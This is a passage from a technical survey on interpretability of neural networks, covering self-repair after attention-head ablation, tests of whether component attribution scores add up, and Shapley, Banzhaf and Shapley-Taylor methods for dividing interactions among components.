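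Normalization offsets part of the loss because its scale changes when a head is removed, which is also why a frozen contribution differs from the true direct effect. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Dividing by a smaller scale then enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. If the remaining 14.5 grows by 2%, to 14.79, the logit drops by only 0.21, so the change in scale has made up for more than half of the loss.

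The same change affects a logit difference much less, because the value being enlarged is smaller. For the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the drop would be 0.44. Normalisation therefore probably accounts for little of the self-repair in the IOI circuit, even if it has a large effect on single logits.

The ablation method also affects the scale. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with output from other text shrank the residual stream on 91% of the selected tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the stream on 99% of them, and replacing it with zero shrank the stream on all of them.

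The study puts normalisation's share at about 30%, but describes this in one place as 30% of the head's direct effect, after limiting the share on each token to between 0 and 100%, and elsewhere as up to about 30% of the self-repair. These are different quantities. If later components restore 70% of a direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is 43% of the repair. The study presents the number as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

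### Erasers that stop erasing

The rest of the repair comes from later heads and MLP layers. Within the last MLP layer, a few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most responsive neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons are erasers, meaning that they lower the answer's logit in the intact run and lower it less after the ablation.

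The neurons that compensate for a removed head vary from token to token. Across the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had the most self-repair, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of them. Perhaps 40% of the layer's neurons also made small changes that largely cancelled out. The study does not report the average share of self-repair due to the few most responsive neurons, because slight changes to the experiment could have altered it.

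Attention heads can also erase, through copy suppression: a head attends to a token that earlier components already predict and lowers its logit. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit do this to "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how the later heads changed after this ablation and found that the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, explained 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

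### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

A perfectly dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with a small construction. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are gone, let $a$ be the backup's activation, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,a$$

When $q$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $a$ is, so the backup's ablation effect and gradient are both zero. An unconnected head with the same activation would have the same scores, but the whole output depends on $a$ when $q$ is 0.

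Their method, CoAx, therefore measures every candidate head twice. Write $\delta_u$ for the change in the logits when a researcher ablates head $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u\mid S}$ for the change when the primary set $S$ is already missing. The score is the growth in size:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact run, averaged over prompts, so shifting all the logits equally does not affect it. Subtracting the first measurement keeps a head from ranking highly just because it was already important.

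The difference $\delta_{u\mid S} - \delta_u$ corresponds to the cross-interaction between head $u$ and the set $S$, with $S$ treated as one unit, measured on every logit. It includes interactions of every order between $u$ and members of $S$. The score is a difference of squared sizes, so it can rank heads but can't be used as a term in a sum of effects.

The main test was the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where the intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57. They set head outputs to zero and measured these drops:

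| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of the eleven heads was almost twice the sum of their individual effects, while random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Subtracting each group's separate effect from the joint effect gives a cross-interaction between the two groups of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72.

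The first row shows that additive scores can still be poor measures of importance. The name movers' single effects add up to almost exactly their joint effect, but their direct contributions add up to 2.52, about nine times the joint effect. Self-repair masks about the same share of the group's contribution as of each member's.

Gong and colleagues also measured where the missing 2.52 went:

| Direct contribution | Intact | Name movers removed |
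|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gain about 1.1 and the other heads together gain about 1.2, so roughly half of the repair comes from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. These heads include the two negative name movers, so the result is in line with the 39% that *Copy Suppression* attributes to those two, although the studies may not be exactly comparable.

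### How well the method recovers the known backups

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. CoAx scored 0.941 on the 141 heads left after excluding the name movers. Ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based method, a version of AtP\* with GradDrop, scored 0.665. Measuring heads only after the removal scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states.

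The top of the ranking is less impressive, with only four of the eight backups in the top eight and six in the top twenty. Mislabeling may explain some of the misses, since at least three of the eight heads labeled as backups hardly behave like backups.

Methods other than CoAx can also find the backups. The difference between AtP\* scores before and after the removal reached 0.938. The change in each head's direct contribution to the logit difference reached 0.971, though Wang and colleagues had originally identified the backups in a similar way. A score based on which heads tend to be active together with the name movers reached 0.93 and didn't require removing anything.

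To test whether the selected heads produce the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they fixed the eight labelled backups instead, and by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread, when they fixed random sets.

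Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In twelve tests on GPT-2 small with different prompt templates and primary sets, the rank correlation between a head's CoAx score and the repair it carried was positive in eleven, but the overall average was only 0.12. A researcher also has to supply the primary set, so the method can't find a redundant group on its own.

### Disagreement without any repair

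A component can appear decisive under activation patching but dispensable under ablation, even without self-repair. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that this can happen in a purely additive model, where no component responds to any other.

Unlike patching, weight ablation edits the model's parameters, so it affects every run. Removing one direction from a head's output matrix subtracts exactly one term from what the head writes. In the theory, patching a component changes the output by the difference between what the component writes on two prompts, while ablating it changes the output by the amount it writes on one.

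Suppose a model answers John when its score is negative and Mary when it is positive. Two components each contribute −1 to the score on a prompt where the model favours John, and +2 on a prompt where it favours Mary. Patching one component from the Mary run into the John run gives −1 + 2 = +1, which flips the answer. Removing one component from the John run leaves −1, so the answer stays the same. Patching either component is therefore enough to change the answer to Mary, even though neither component alone is necessary for the answer John.

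Conversely, a component that writes +5 on both prompts has no patching effect but a large ablation effect, so neither score sets a limit on the other.

Khemais points out that this resembles the usual evidence for self-repair. But a researcher who compared the direct and total effects of the same intervention, as McGrath and colleagues did, would not count it as self-repair. In the example, the direct and total effects are both 3 for patching and both 1 for removal, so the gap is zero in each case. The theory is a reason not to infer repair from two different kinds of score, but it doesn't explain away the Hydra effect.

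In a real transformer, an MLP layer also reads the output of the heads in its own layer, so removing a head changes what the MLP writes. Khemais derives a formula for this interaction and tests it on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 combinations of ablations, the additive model predicted the edited network less well as the interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clean threshold, but it did not hold in the other 25.

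### Why would a model repair itself?

Nobody ablates a model during training, so using parameters to survive ablation seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup components might come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero and so would reward a model for having backups. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved, because their Chinchilla model compensated for ablations despite being trained without dropout. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary, but it may still have made the backups in GPT-2 stronger.

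They conjecture instead that training occasionally breaks components and so acts as a "natural dropout". They also mention superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This overlap could make redundancy likely, but they tested neither idea.

Copy suppression has better evidence, at least for part of the repair in one circuit. A head that suppresses confident predictions will automatically suppress them less when they weaken, so the model doesn't need to have learned anything about failure.

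*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* favours a broader account, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and many layers correct whatever error remains in it. If an earlier head fails to correct an error, a later head with the same ability can do so instead. In support, the study found that some heads write less when their own output is added to their input, as expected if they respond to the remaining error. Backup name movers also began to move names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and some of them move names in ordinary text without any ablation.

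The hypothesis can't explain every head. Previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, though this is only an informal observation. The S-inhibition heads are part of a multi-step circuit that other layers could not easily duplicate.

### Is some of the repair an artefact?

Ablating a component can put the model in an internal state that no real prompt would produce. The later components were not trained for that state, so what looks like repair may be an accident. Repair by normalisation is a clear example, because it follows from the arithmetic of rescaling. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* therefore recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

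The objection applies to Gong and colleagues' main results, which used zero ablation, but several of their checks suggest that the backups' response is more than an accident. Holding the normalisation scales fixed left about 80% of the backups' growth in place and raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. Replacing outputs with averages, samples from other prompts or random noise gave AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. Removing the 16 best matches gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the known backups did not stand out, as they would have if they were reacting to damage in general.

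Erasure, at least, happens without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers write on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to write in a direction partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. In OLMo 7B, the pattern appeared about a fifth of the way through training.

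Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output and measured how the next layer responded. The correction grew when they doubled the output and shrank when they weakened it. When they removed the output completely, the next layer in many cases switched to writing in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that full removal is an unnatural state and that the response to it may be a separate mechanism. Because they compared whole output vectors, their results don't show how much of any particular answer's logit the next layer would restore.

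The two families without this pattern are GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link its absence to dropout, which both designs use. If they are right, dropout may reduce one form of correction between layers, even though researchers first proposed dropout as the cause of self-repair. The backups in GPT-2 small, the best-studied case of self-repair, would also be a poor guide to how layers correct one another in many newer models.

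## How well do summed scores predict the removal of many components?

The sum of several components' scores predicts how much performance will drop when those components are removed together. Researchers can test whether scores add this way by fitting them on some sets of components and using them to predict the effect of removing other sets. In the few published tests, sums predict moderately well for random sets but can be badly wrong for sets whose components affect one another.

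### Two ways to test a sum

The simplest test is to add up the effects of removing each component alone and compare the total with the effect of removing them all together. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the total is within 19% of the joint effect, partly because the interactions between heads cancel, but it is far off for the name movers and their backups. A single comparison of this kind is therefore weak evidence for or against additivity.

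In a more demanding test, the researcher removes many sets of components, one set at a time, and measures the drop for each. The researcher then fits one score per component so that the summed scores match these drops as closely as possible, and checks whether the scores predict the drops for sets left out of the fitting. A fitted score may differ from the effect of removing that component alone. For example, a head that does nothing until another head is missing can still get a positive score.

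The removed sets also have to contain different combinations of components. If A and B are always removed together, the data determine their combined effect but not how much each contributes.

### Scoring components from random sets

Kramár and colleagues needed additivity for a practical reason. Some of the methods they compared with attribution patching noise many components in one run, and these methods rely on what they call the node additivity assumption, an approximate form of set additivity. (A node is a component at one token position.)

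One such method, subset sampling, puts each component into a random set with probability $p$, independently of the others. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Every run therefore adds information about every component, and each run can use a different prompt pair.

The expected score is easy to work out if only pairs interact. Write $x_{ij}$ for the cross-interaction of components $i$ and $j$, so that

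$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(i) + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} x_{ij}$$

A set that contains $i$ also contains any other component with probability $p$, and any two others with probability $p^2$. The average effect of these sets is

$$E(i) + p\sum_{j \neq i} E(j) + p\sum_{j \neq i} x_{ij} + p^2 \sum_{\substack{j<k \\ j,k \neq i}} x_{jk}$$

For sets without $i$, the average consists of only the second and fourth terms. Subtracting it leaves

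$$E_p(i) = E(i) + p\sum_{j \neq i} x_{ij}$$

Kramár and colleagues prove the same result and treat the second term as a bias, because they wanted the single effect. They tried $p = 0.01$ and $p = 0.03$, after finding early on that larger values did worse. The drawback of a small $p$ is that few sets contain a given component, only about ten in every thousand at $p = 0.01$.

"Bias" is the right word only if a component's single effect is its true importance. The score measures the effect of removing the component from an otherwise intact model when $p$ is close to 0, and from a model where nearly everything else is already gone when $p$ is close to 1. Both effects are real, and it isn't obvious which one should count as the component's importance.

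The invented model with components A, B and C shows how much the scores can change. Its single effects are 1, 1 and 0, and its only interaction is +2, between A and C.

| Chance of removal, $p$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Sum of scores | $R^2$ of the best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 2.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
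| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 0.97 |

C looks irrelevant in the first row and almost twice as important as B in the last row. The scores sum to the true joint effect of 4 only at $p = 0.5$, where they are Banzhaf values from game theory.

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in joint effects that a model explains. When components enter the sets independently, the expected score $E_p(i)$ is also the slope that least squares would assign to component $i$, and with only pair interactions the best additive model reaches

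$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i E_p(i)^2}{\sum_i E_p(i)^2 + p(1-p)\sum_{i<j} x_{ij}^2}$$

At $p = 0.01$, only one set in 10,000 contains both A and C, so their interaction rarely matters and the fit is excellent. But the same scores predict a drop of 2.04 when all three components are removed, and the actual drop is 4. A high $R^2$ is therefore good evidence of accuracy only for sets like those tested.

Kramár and colleagues also used subset sampling to check for components that AtP\* had missed. They set aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest, noised random sets of the rest, and calculated an upper limit on the effect of any missed component. This limit assumes that effects add. Suppose a missed component has a single effect of 0.5, but its interactions with 2,000 others average −0.01 and so total −20. At $p = 0.03$, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the check could wrongly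 rule it out. Their log-probability metric may also introduce interactions.

### Fitting scores to tens of thousands of removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turned the held-out test into a scoring method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They worked mainly with image classifiers, where a component was usually a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. For each image, they set the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero and recorded the margin, which is the right class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. They repeated this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the model, and fitted

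$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the score of component $i$ and $b$ is a constant.

The scores were tested on new random sets of removed components by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual margins. For a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the scores were fitted with 10% of the filters removed.

| Share of filters removed in the test | Average correlation | Square of the correlation |
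|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 12.5% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The decline is gentle, though the range is narrow and even the largest sets leave 85% of the filters in place.

In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, removing 5% of the filters at a time (about 1,136), the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. The best alternative, which measured each filter's single effect and added them up, had a correlation of 0.34. An additive model can therefore be a fair approximation even where sums of single effects are poor. The expectation derived above suggests a likely reason, which is that each fitted score includes the filter's average interaction with the thousand or so others that are missing, while a single effect includes none of these interactions.

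Predictions can correlate well with the measured damage even if their scale is wrong. The fitting procedure also can't determine the overall level of the scores, because all the sets it uses for one model have the same size. Adding 0.001 to every weight and lowering $b$ to match would leave the predictions for sets of that size unchanged. For sets of another size, it would shift every prediction by the same amount, which a correlation within that size can't detect. The results therefore indicate which sets of a given size do the most damage, but not whether the scores add up to the right amount of damage.

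Shah and colleagues then used the scores to choose which components to remove. Zeroing eight filters in the ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. In a version trained to recognise water birds and land birds, removing 210 filters raised accuracy on the group of images it had classified least accurately from 64% to 83%. These results are useful because the sets were not drawn at random. They confirm the direction of a joint effect, which is easier to predict than its size. Shah and colleagues report that the method also gave predictive scores for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

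### Additivity in the IOI circuit

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) reports a held-out test on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The name comes from scanning methods that reconstruct individual values from many combined measurements. Removing a set of heads gives one equation about their scores, and removing many different sets gives enough equations to solve for each score.

The test covered 13 heads, made up of three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers. Erramilli removed 240 combinations of these heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average on prompts of the same template, and measured the logit difference averaged over 256 pairs of names. The additive model used the number of heads removed from each group. It could fit a case where losing four backups does more than twice the damage of losing two, but it could not represent an effect of one group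 that depends on another. Each of the other models added a product of two groups' counts.

| Model | $R^2$ on held-out sets | Average error in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| additive | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| + name movers × backups | 0.774 | 0.377 |
| + name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 | 0.259 |
| + backups × negative name movers | 0.754 | 0.386 |
| + all three products | 0.907 | 0.236 |

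Scoring each head separately gave an $R^2$ of 0.759, no meaningful improvement over the group counts. But one interaction term between the name movers and the negative name movers removed more than half of the unexplained variation and a third of the average error. That gain appeared in all 200 of Erramilli's data splits. The backup term gave a small gain in 199 of them.

Removing whole groups shows where the large term comes from. Averaged over eight prompt conditions, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.30, while removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.27. An additive model predicts that removing both would raise it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. The cross-interaction is therefore +1.83. This fits copy suppression, since the negative heads have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

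The name movers and backups had a cross-interaction of +1.08, in line with the pattern that Gong and colleagues found. This interaction is large, but its term improved $R^2$ by only 0.022, partly because it is spread over 24 possible pairs of heads. That is 0.045 per pair, compared with 0.305 for each of the six pairs of a name mover and a negative name mover. The choice of test sets also contributed, since the interaction is strongest when both groups are entirely removed and most of the sets removed only some of each. Erramilli had deliberately included extra sets with at least two name movers missing, so an ordinary random sample would probably have made the backup term look even less useful.

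These measurements also give a real case of a score that depends on how much else is missing. Treat each group as a single component and keep only the pair interactions. The negative name movers' interactions with the other two groups sum to about 2.33, so their score is

$$E_p = -2.27 + 2.33\,p$$

When little else is missing, they look like the most harmful heads in the circuit. Their score is −1.1 if each of the other two groups has an even chance of being missing, and about zero if both are gone. Including the three-way interaction, which this formula leaves out, would make that last score slightly positive. Over the same range, the name movers' score rises from 0.30 to 3.2.

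### Mean ablation and zero ablation

Erramilli repeated the group removals using zero ablation. In the table, a positive effect means that the logit difference fell. Some entries were calculated from the published figures by subtraction or multiplication.

| | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the name movers | 0.30 | about −0.1 |
| Effect of removing the negative name movers | −2.27 | −2.34 |
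| Effect of removing both | −0.14 | −0.77 |
| Name movers × negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers × backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backups × negative name movers | about 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Three-way interaction | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The pair interactions keep the same order under both methods in all eight prompt conditions. The name movers' own effect is less stable. Removing all three under zero ablation seems to help the model slightly, but Gong and colleagues measured a drop of 0.28 when they used zero ablation on different prompts. In this circuit, the interactions are therefore better established than one of the main effects that a simple sum would include.

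The three-way interaction is almost twice as large under zero ablation, so pair terms would probably predict less well there. Nobody has checked this on held-out sets, because Erramilli ran the predictive test only with mean ablation. The test also used only one template and left the other 131 heads intact.

### When an additive model is enough

Some errors in a sum are much easier to correct than those caused by interactions. Erramilli trained a small transformer on sequences with a known hidden state and pushed its activations along chosen directions. Gradient-based scores explained 82% of the variation in the response to large pushes, falling short because the response levelled off and the gradients overestimated it. Multiplying every score by the same fitted factor raised the figure to 96%, and eight measurements were enough to estimate the factor fairly well.

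No such factor can account for a missing interaction. In an artificial system with 64 components and known interactions, every additive method had an $R^2$ below 0.5, even with 256 measurements. A model with pair terms predicted the held-out responses almost perfectly.

Whether interactions appear depends partly on what counts as a component. Erramilli used Tracr to compile a program that detects "A followed by B". An additive model explained all of the variation when the components included the finished detector. When they included only "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", it explained about half, and adding the product of the two raised this to 100%. The computation was the same in both cases, so additivity across attention heads depends partly on the choice to divide the model into heads.

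Additive scores predicted combined effects very well in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Erramilli added vectors at various combinations of eight layers and measured how much the model's preference shifted between refusing a request and complying with it. The additive model had an $R^2$ of 0.983 on held-out combinations. Including terms for all 28 pairs of layers changed the $R^2$ by less than 0.001.

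That result is only weak evidence about removing components. Adding a vector at layer 8 leaves the signal arriving from layer 5 in place, while patching a layer-8 component overwrites its response to layer 5. Adding vectors therefore can't cause serial overlap, and in a linear model their effects would add exactly. The Qwen experiment tests for non-linear interactions, but when components are removed, serial overlap can also make the summed scores wrong.

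### Learned surrogates in particle physics

A researcher can train a small, flexible model to imitate the large one and read the interactions from it, instead of choosing interaction terms by hand. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* for transformers that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. They cite COAR as an additive method and argue that such a method is not enough for jets, because a jet's structure lies in the relationships among pairs and triplets of its particles.

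For each jet, they made 50,000 copies with a little random noise added to the particles' measurements. They then trained a surrogate model to predict how the large model's logits would shift. The surrogate was a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a smooth curve for each of its connections, so the researchers could differentiate it. Its second derivatives gave a score for each pair of particles, and its third derivatives gave one for each triplet.

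The Particle Transformer architecture receives information about pairs of particles directly. Its surrogates had a median $R^2$ of about 0.99 on held-out perturbations, compared with medians between 0.85 and 0.88 for an eight-block transformer with standard attention. Laatu and colleagues also compared the pair scores with a standard physical measure of how pairs of particles share a jet's energy. For jets with two cores, the rank correlation was about 0.3 in Particle Transformer and about zero with standard attention. The correlation was weaker for triplets.

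Despite the title, the method perturbs input particles and not parts of the network, so it is only a template for scoring heads or neurons. Laatu and colleagues didn't fit an additive model for comparison. Small perturbations often have nearly additive effects, so an $R^2$ of 0.99 could come mostly from the first-order terms. The second and third derivatives, which the interaction scores depend on entirely, could still be inaccurate.

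### Small sets, random sets and close prompts

A set of $k$ components contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so if interactions mostly have the same sign, the error in a sum grows roughly with the square of the set's size, while the sum itself grows only in proportion to the size. Sums are therefore more reliable for small sets, but they can be inaccurate even for two heads that overlap, such as the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6.

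Adding up scores is safer for random sets because they seldom include both members of an interacting pair. The eleven name movers and backups form 24 pairs of one name mover and one backup, while a random set of eleven from GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains an average of 0.13 of those pairs. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that random sets of this size are roughly additive but the eleven chosen heads are not. Circuit studies remove chosen sets, so a good fit on random sets is weak support for adding up the scores of a circuit, whose members were selected because they work together.

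The evidence that summed scores predict better when the prompts are close is more indirect, because COAR and Erramilli's IOI test used zeros or averages instead of activations from a corrupted prompt. Halving the change in every activation halves the first-order effects but cuts an interaction caused by curvature to about a quarter, which fits what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for similar prompts.

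Serial overlap doesn't shrink in the same way. In the example where B copies A, halving every change reduces the sum of the single effects from 3 to 1.5 and the joint effect from 2 to 1, so the sum is still 50% too high.

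## How can interactions be measured and shared out among components?

A researcher could find every interaction by removing every possible set of components, but $n$ components have $2^n$ subsets, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Measuring only the pairs takes 10,296 runs on each prompt, and the triples take another 487,344. A researcher with a complete list of interactions would still have to choose how to turn them into one score per component. For example, if removing two heads together lowers performance by 0.7 more than the sum of their individual effects, the researcher has to decide how much of the extra 0.7 to assign to each head.

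### The Shapley value

Game theory has a standard rule for dividing a reward that several players earn jointly, the Shapley value. For a model, imagine removing all the components one at a time in a random order, and crediting each with the further drop in logit difference when it goes. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[E(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - E(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

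Here $\pi$ is an order of removal and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that go before $i$ in that order.

In any one order, the credits sum to the joint effect, because they are the successive changes between the intact model and the model with every component removed. Each component's average credit across orders is its score, so the scores also sum to the joint effect. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) lists this as one of four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The others are that interchangeable components get equal scores, that a component that never changes the output gets zero, and that the scores for the sum of two metrics are the sums of the separate scores.

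In the invented model with components A, B and C, removing A has an effect of 1 if C is still there and 3 if C is already gone. Each case occurs in half of the removal orders, so A's Shapley value is 2. Removing C has an effect of 0 before A is removed and 2 afterward, so C's value is 1. Removing B always has an effect of 1, so its value is also 1. The three values sum to the joint effect of 4.

If only pairs interact, the average has a simple form. Component $j$ goes before $i$ in half of the orders, so $i$ receives half of their cross-interaction $x_{ij}$:

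$$\phi_i = E(i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} x_{ij}$$

Shapley values split each cross-interaction equally among the components involved, so each of three components gets a third. If the induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6 are the only players, adding half of their cross-interaction of −0.50 to each head's single effect gives Shapley values of 0.83 and 0.96.

### What an equal split hides

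With two components, the Shapley value of each is its noising effect plus half of their cross-interaction. This is 1 − 1/2 for each input of an AND gate and 0 + 1/2 for each input of an OR gate, so every input gets 1/2. Two components that independently write 1/2 each would also get 1/2. Removing one component lowers the output by 1 for the AND gate, 0 for the OR gate and 1/2 for the independent pair, so the Shapley value correctly predicts the effect of a single removal only for the independent pair.

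The same averaging makes the direction of patching irrelevant for these gates. Denoising swaps the single effects and reverses the sign of the interaction, but each component still gets half.

Serial overlap gives a less even split. If B copies A and the output is A + B, the Shapley values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A gets full credit for its direct path, and A and B each get half the credit for the path that runs through both. This split is halfway between crediting the shared path to the first component and crediting it to the last.

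### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages the same further drop over all subsets of the other components, weighting each subset equally. This is equivalent to removing each of the other components independently with probability 1/2. The Shapley value instead gives equal total weight to each subset size, which is equivalent to averaging the score uniformly over removal probabilities from 0 to 1.

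Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when components interact only in pairs, but can differ widely otherwise. Suppose any one of ten components is enough to produce an output of 1. Each component then matters only when the other nine are missing. Banzhaf values are computed with each of those nine equally likely to be present or missing, so each component's value is 1/512, and the ten sum to about 0.02. The Shapley values are 1/10 each and sum to 1.

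The Banzhaf value is still attractive because it takes little compute to estimate, since subset sampling uses the same runs for every component. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) compares estimators of it, mostly on decision trees, where the estimates can be checked against exact values. Those experiments score input features rather than parts of a model.

### Shapley values for filters and heads

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 convolutional filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 by dividing its accuracy among them. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average.

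They could not run through every order, so they sampled some at random and took two shortcuts. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. They also stopped sampling a filter once its confidence interval placed it clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

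Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The ranking clearly finds filters that matter together. It is less informative about how the model behaves with many parts missing, because of the first shortcut. If the network stopped working once a tenth of its filters were gone, a filter would be credited with zero in about 90% of the orders, and its score would mostly reflect removals from a nearly intact model.

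*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies the same idea to attention heads in multilingual transformers. It uses gates to switch heads off, and divides among the heads the difference between the full model's task score in one language and its score with every head off. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) computes a separate Shapley value for each output, such as each pixel or logit. Its largest case is Mixtral-8×7B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Some of these experts were specific to one language.

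Sampling is unnecessary when there are few enough players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a head's query, key and value as three players, each either clean or corrupted, so there are only eight combinations. The resulting weights replace an arbitrary split, such as one third each, and the three scores sum to the head's total importance.

A Shapley value divides whatever quantity the researcher chooses, which may not be the effect of removing a head. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) prunes heads using the half-of-each-pair formula, but it divides the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) scores heads by how much their measurements help a separate classifier predict whether the model's answer is right. A head could score well on either measure even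 if removing it made no difference.

### Giving pairs their own scores

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid hiding interactions inside single scores by reporting them separately. Their Shapley-Taylor index has an order $k$, the size of the largest set that gets its own score. At order 2, each component's score is its single effect. A pair's score is its cross-interaction, measured after removing the components that go before both of them in a random order, and averaged over orders. For $n$ components, that gives

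$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{E(T\cup\{i,j\}) - E(T\cup\{i\}) - E(T\cup\{j\}) + E(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

where $N$ is the full set of components.

For a gate with two inputs, $T$ can only be empty, so the pair's score is the cross-interaction. Under noising, an AND gate's inputs score 1 each and the pair scores −1, while an OR gate's inputs score 0 each and the pair scores +1. Each gate's scores sum to 1, as the Shapley values do, but unlike the Shapley values, they differ between the gates and depend on the direction of patching. Under denoising, the two gates exchange scores.

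The index must still assign the effects of interactions larger than its order to the groups it does score. When any one of three components is enough for the output, the only interaction is among all three. At order 2, the index gives each pair 1/3, because the scores have to sum to the joint effect and there is no score for the triple. At order 3, the triple gets the whole effect of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept this in exchange for a shorter explanation.

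An older alternative, the Shapley interaction index, gives each of those pairs a score of 1/2, so the pair scores alone sum to more than the joint effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the index can amplify interactions and give them signs that seem wrong.

An order-2 report on GPT-2 small would contain 10,440 numbers, and computing the pair scores exactly would require evaluating every subset of components. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest either sampling orderings or first using a less compute-intensive method to pick out a few important features.

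### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

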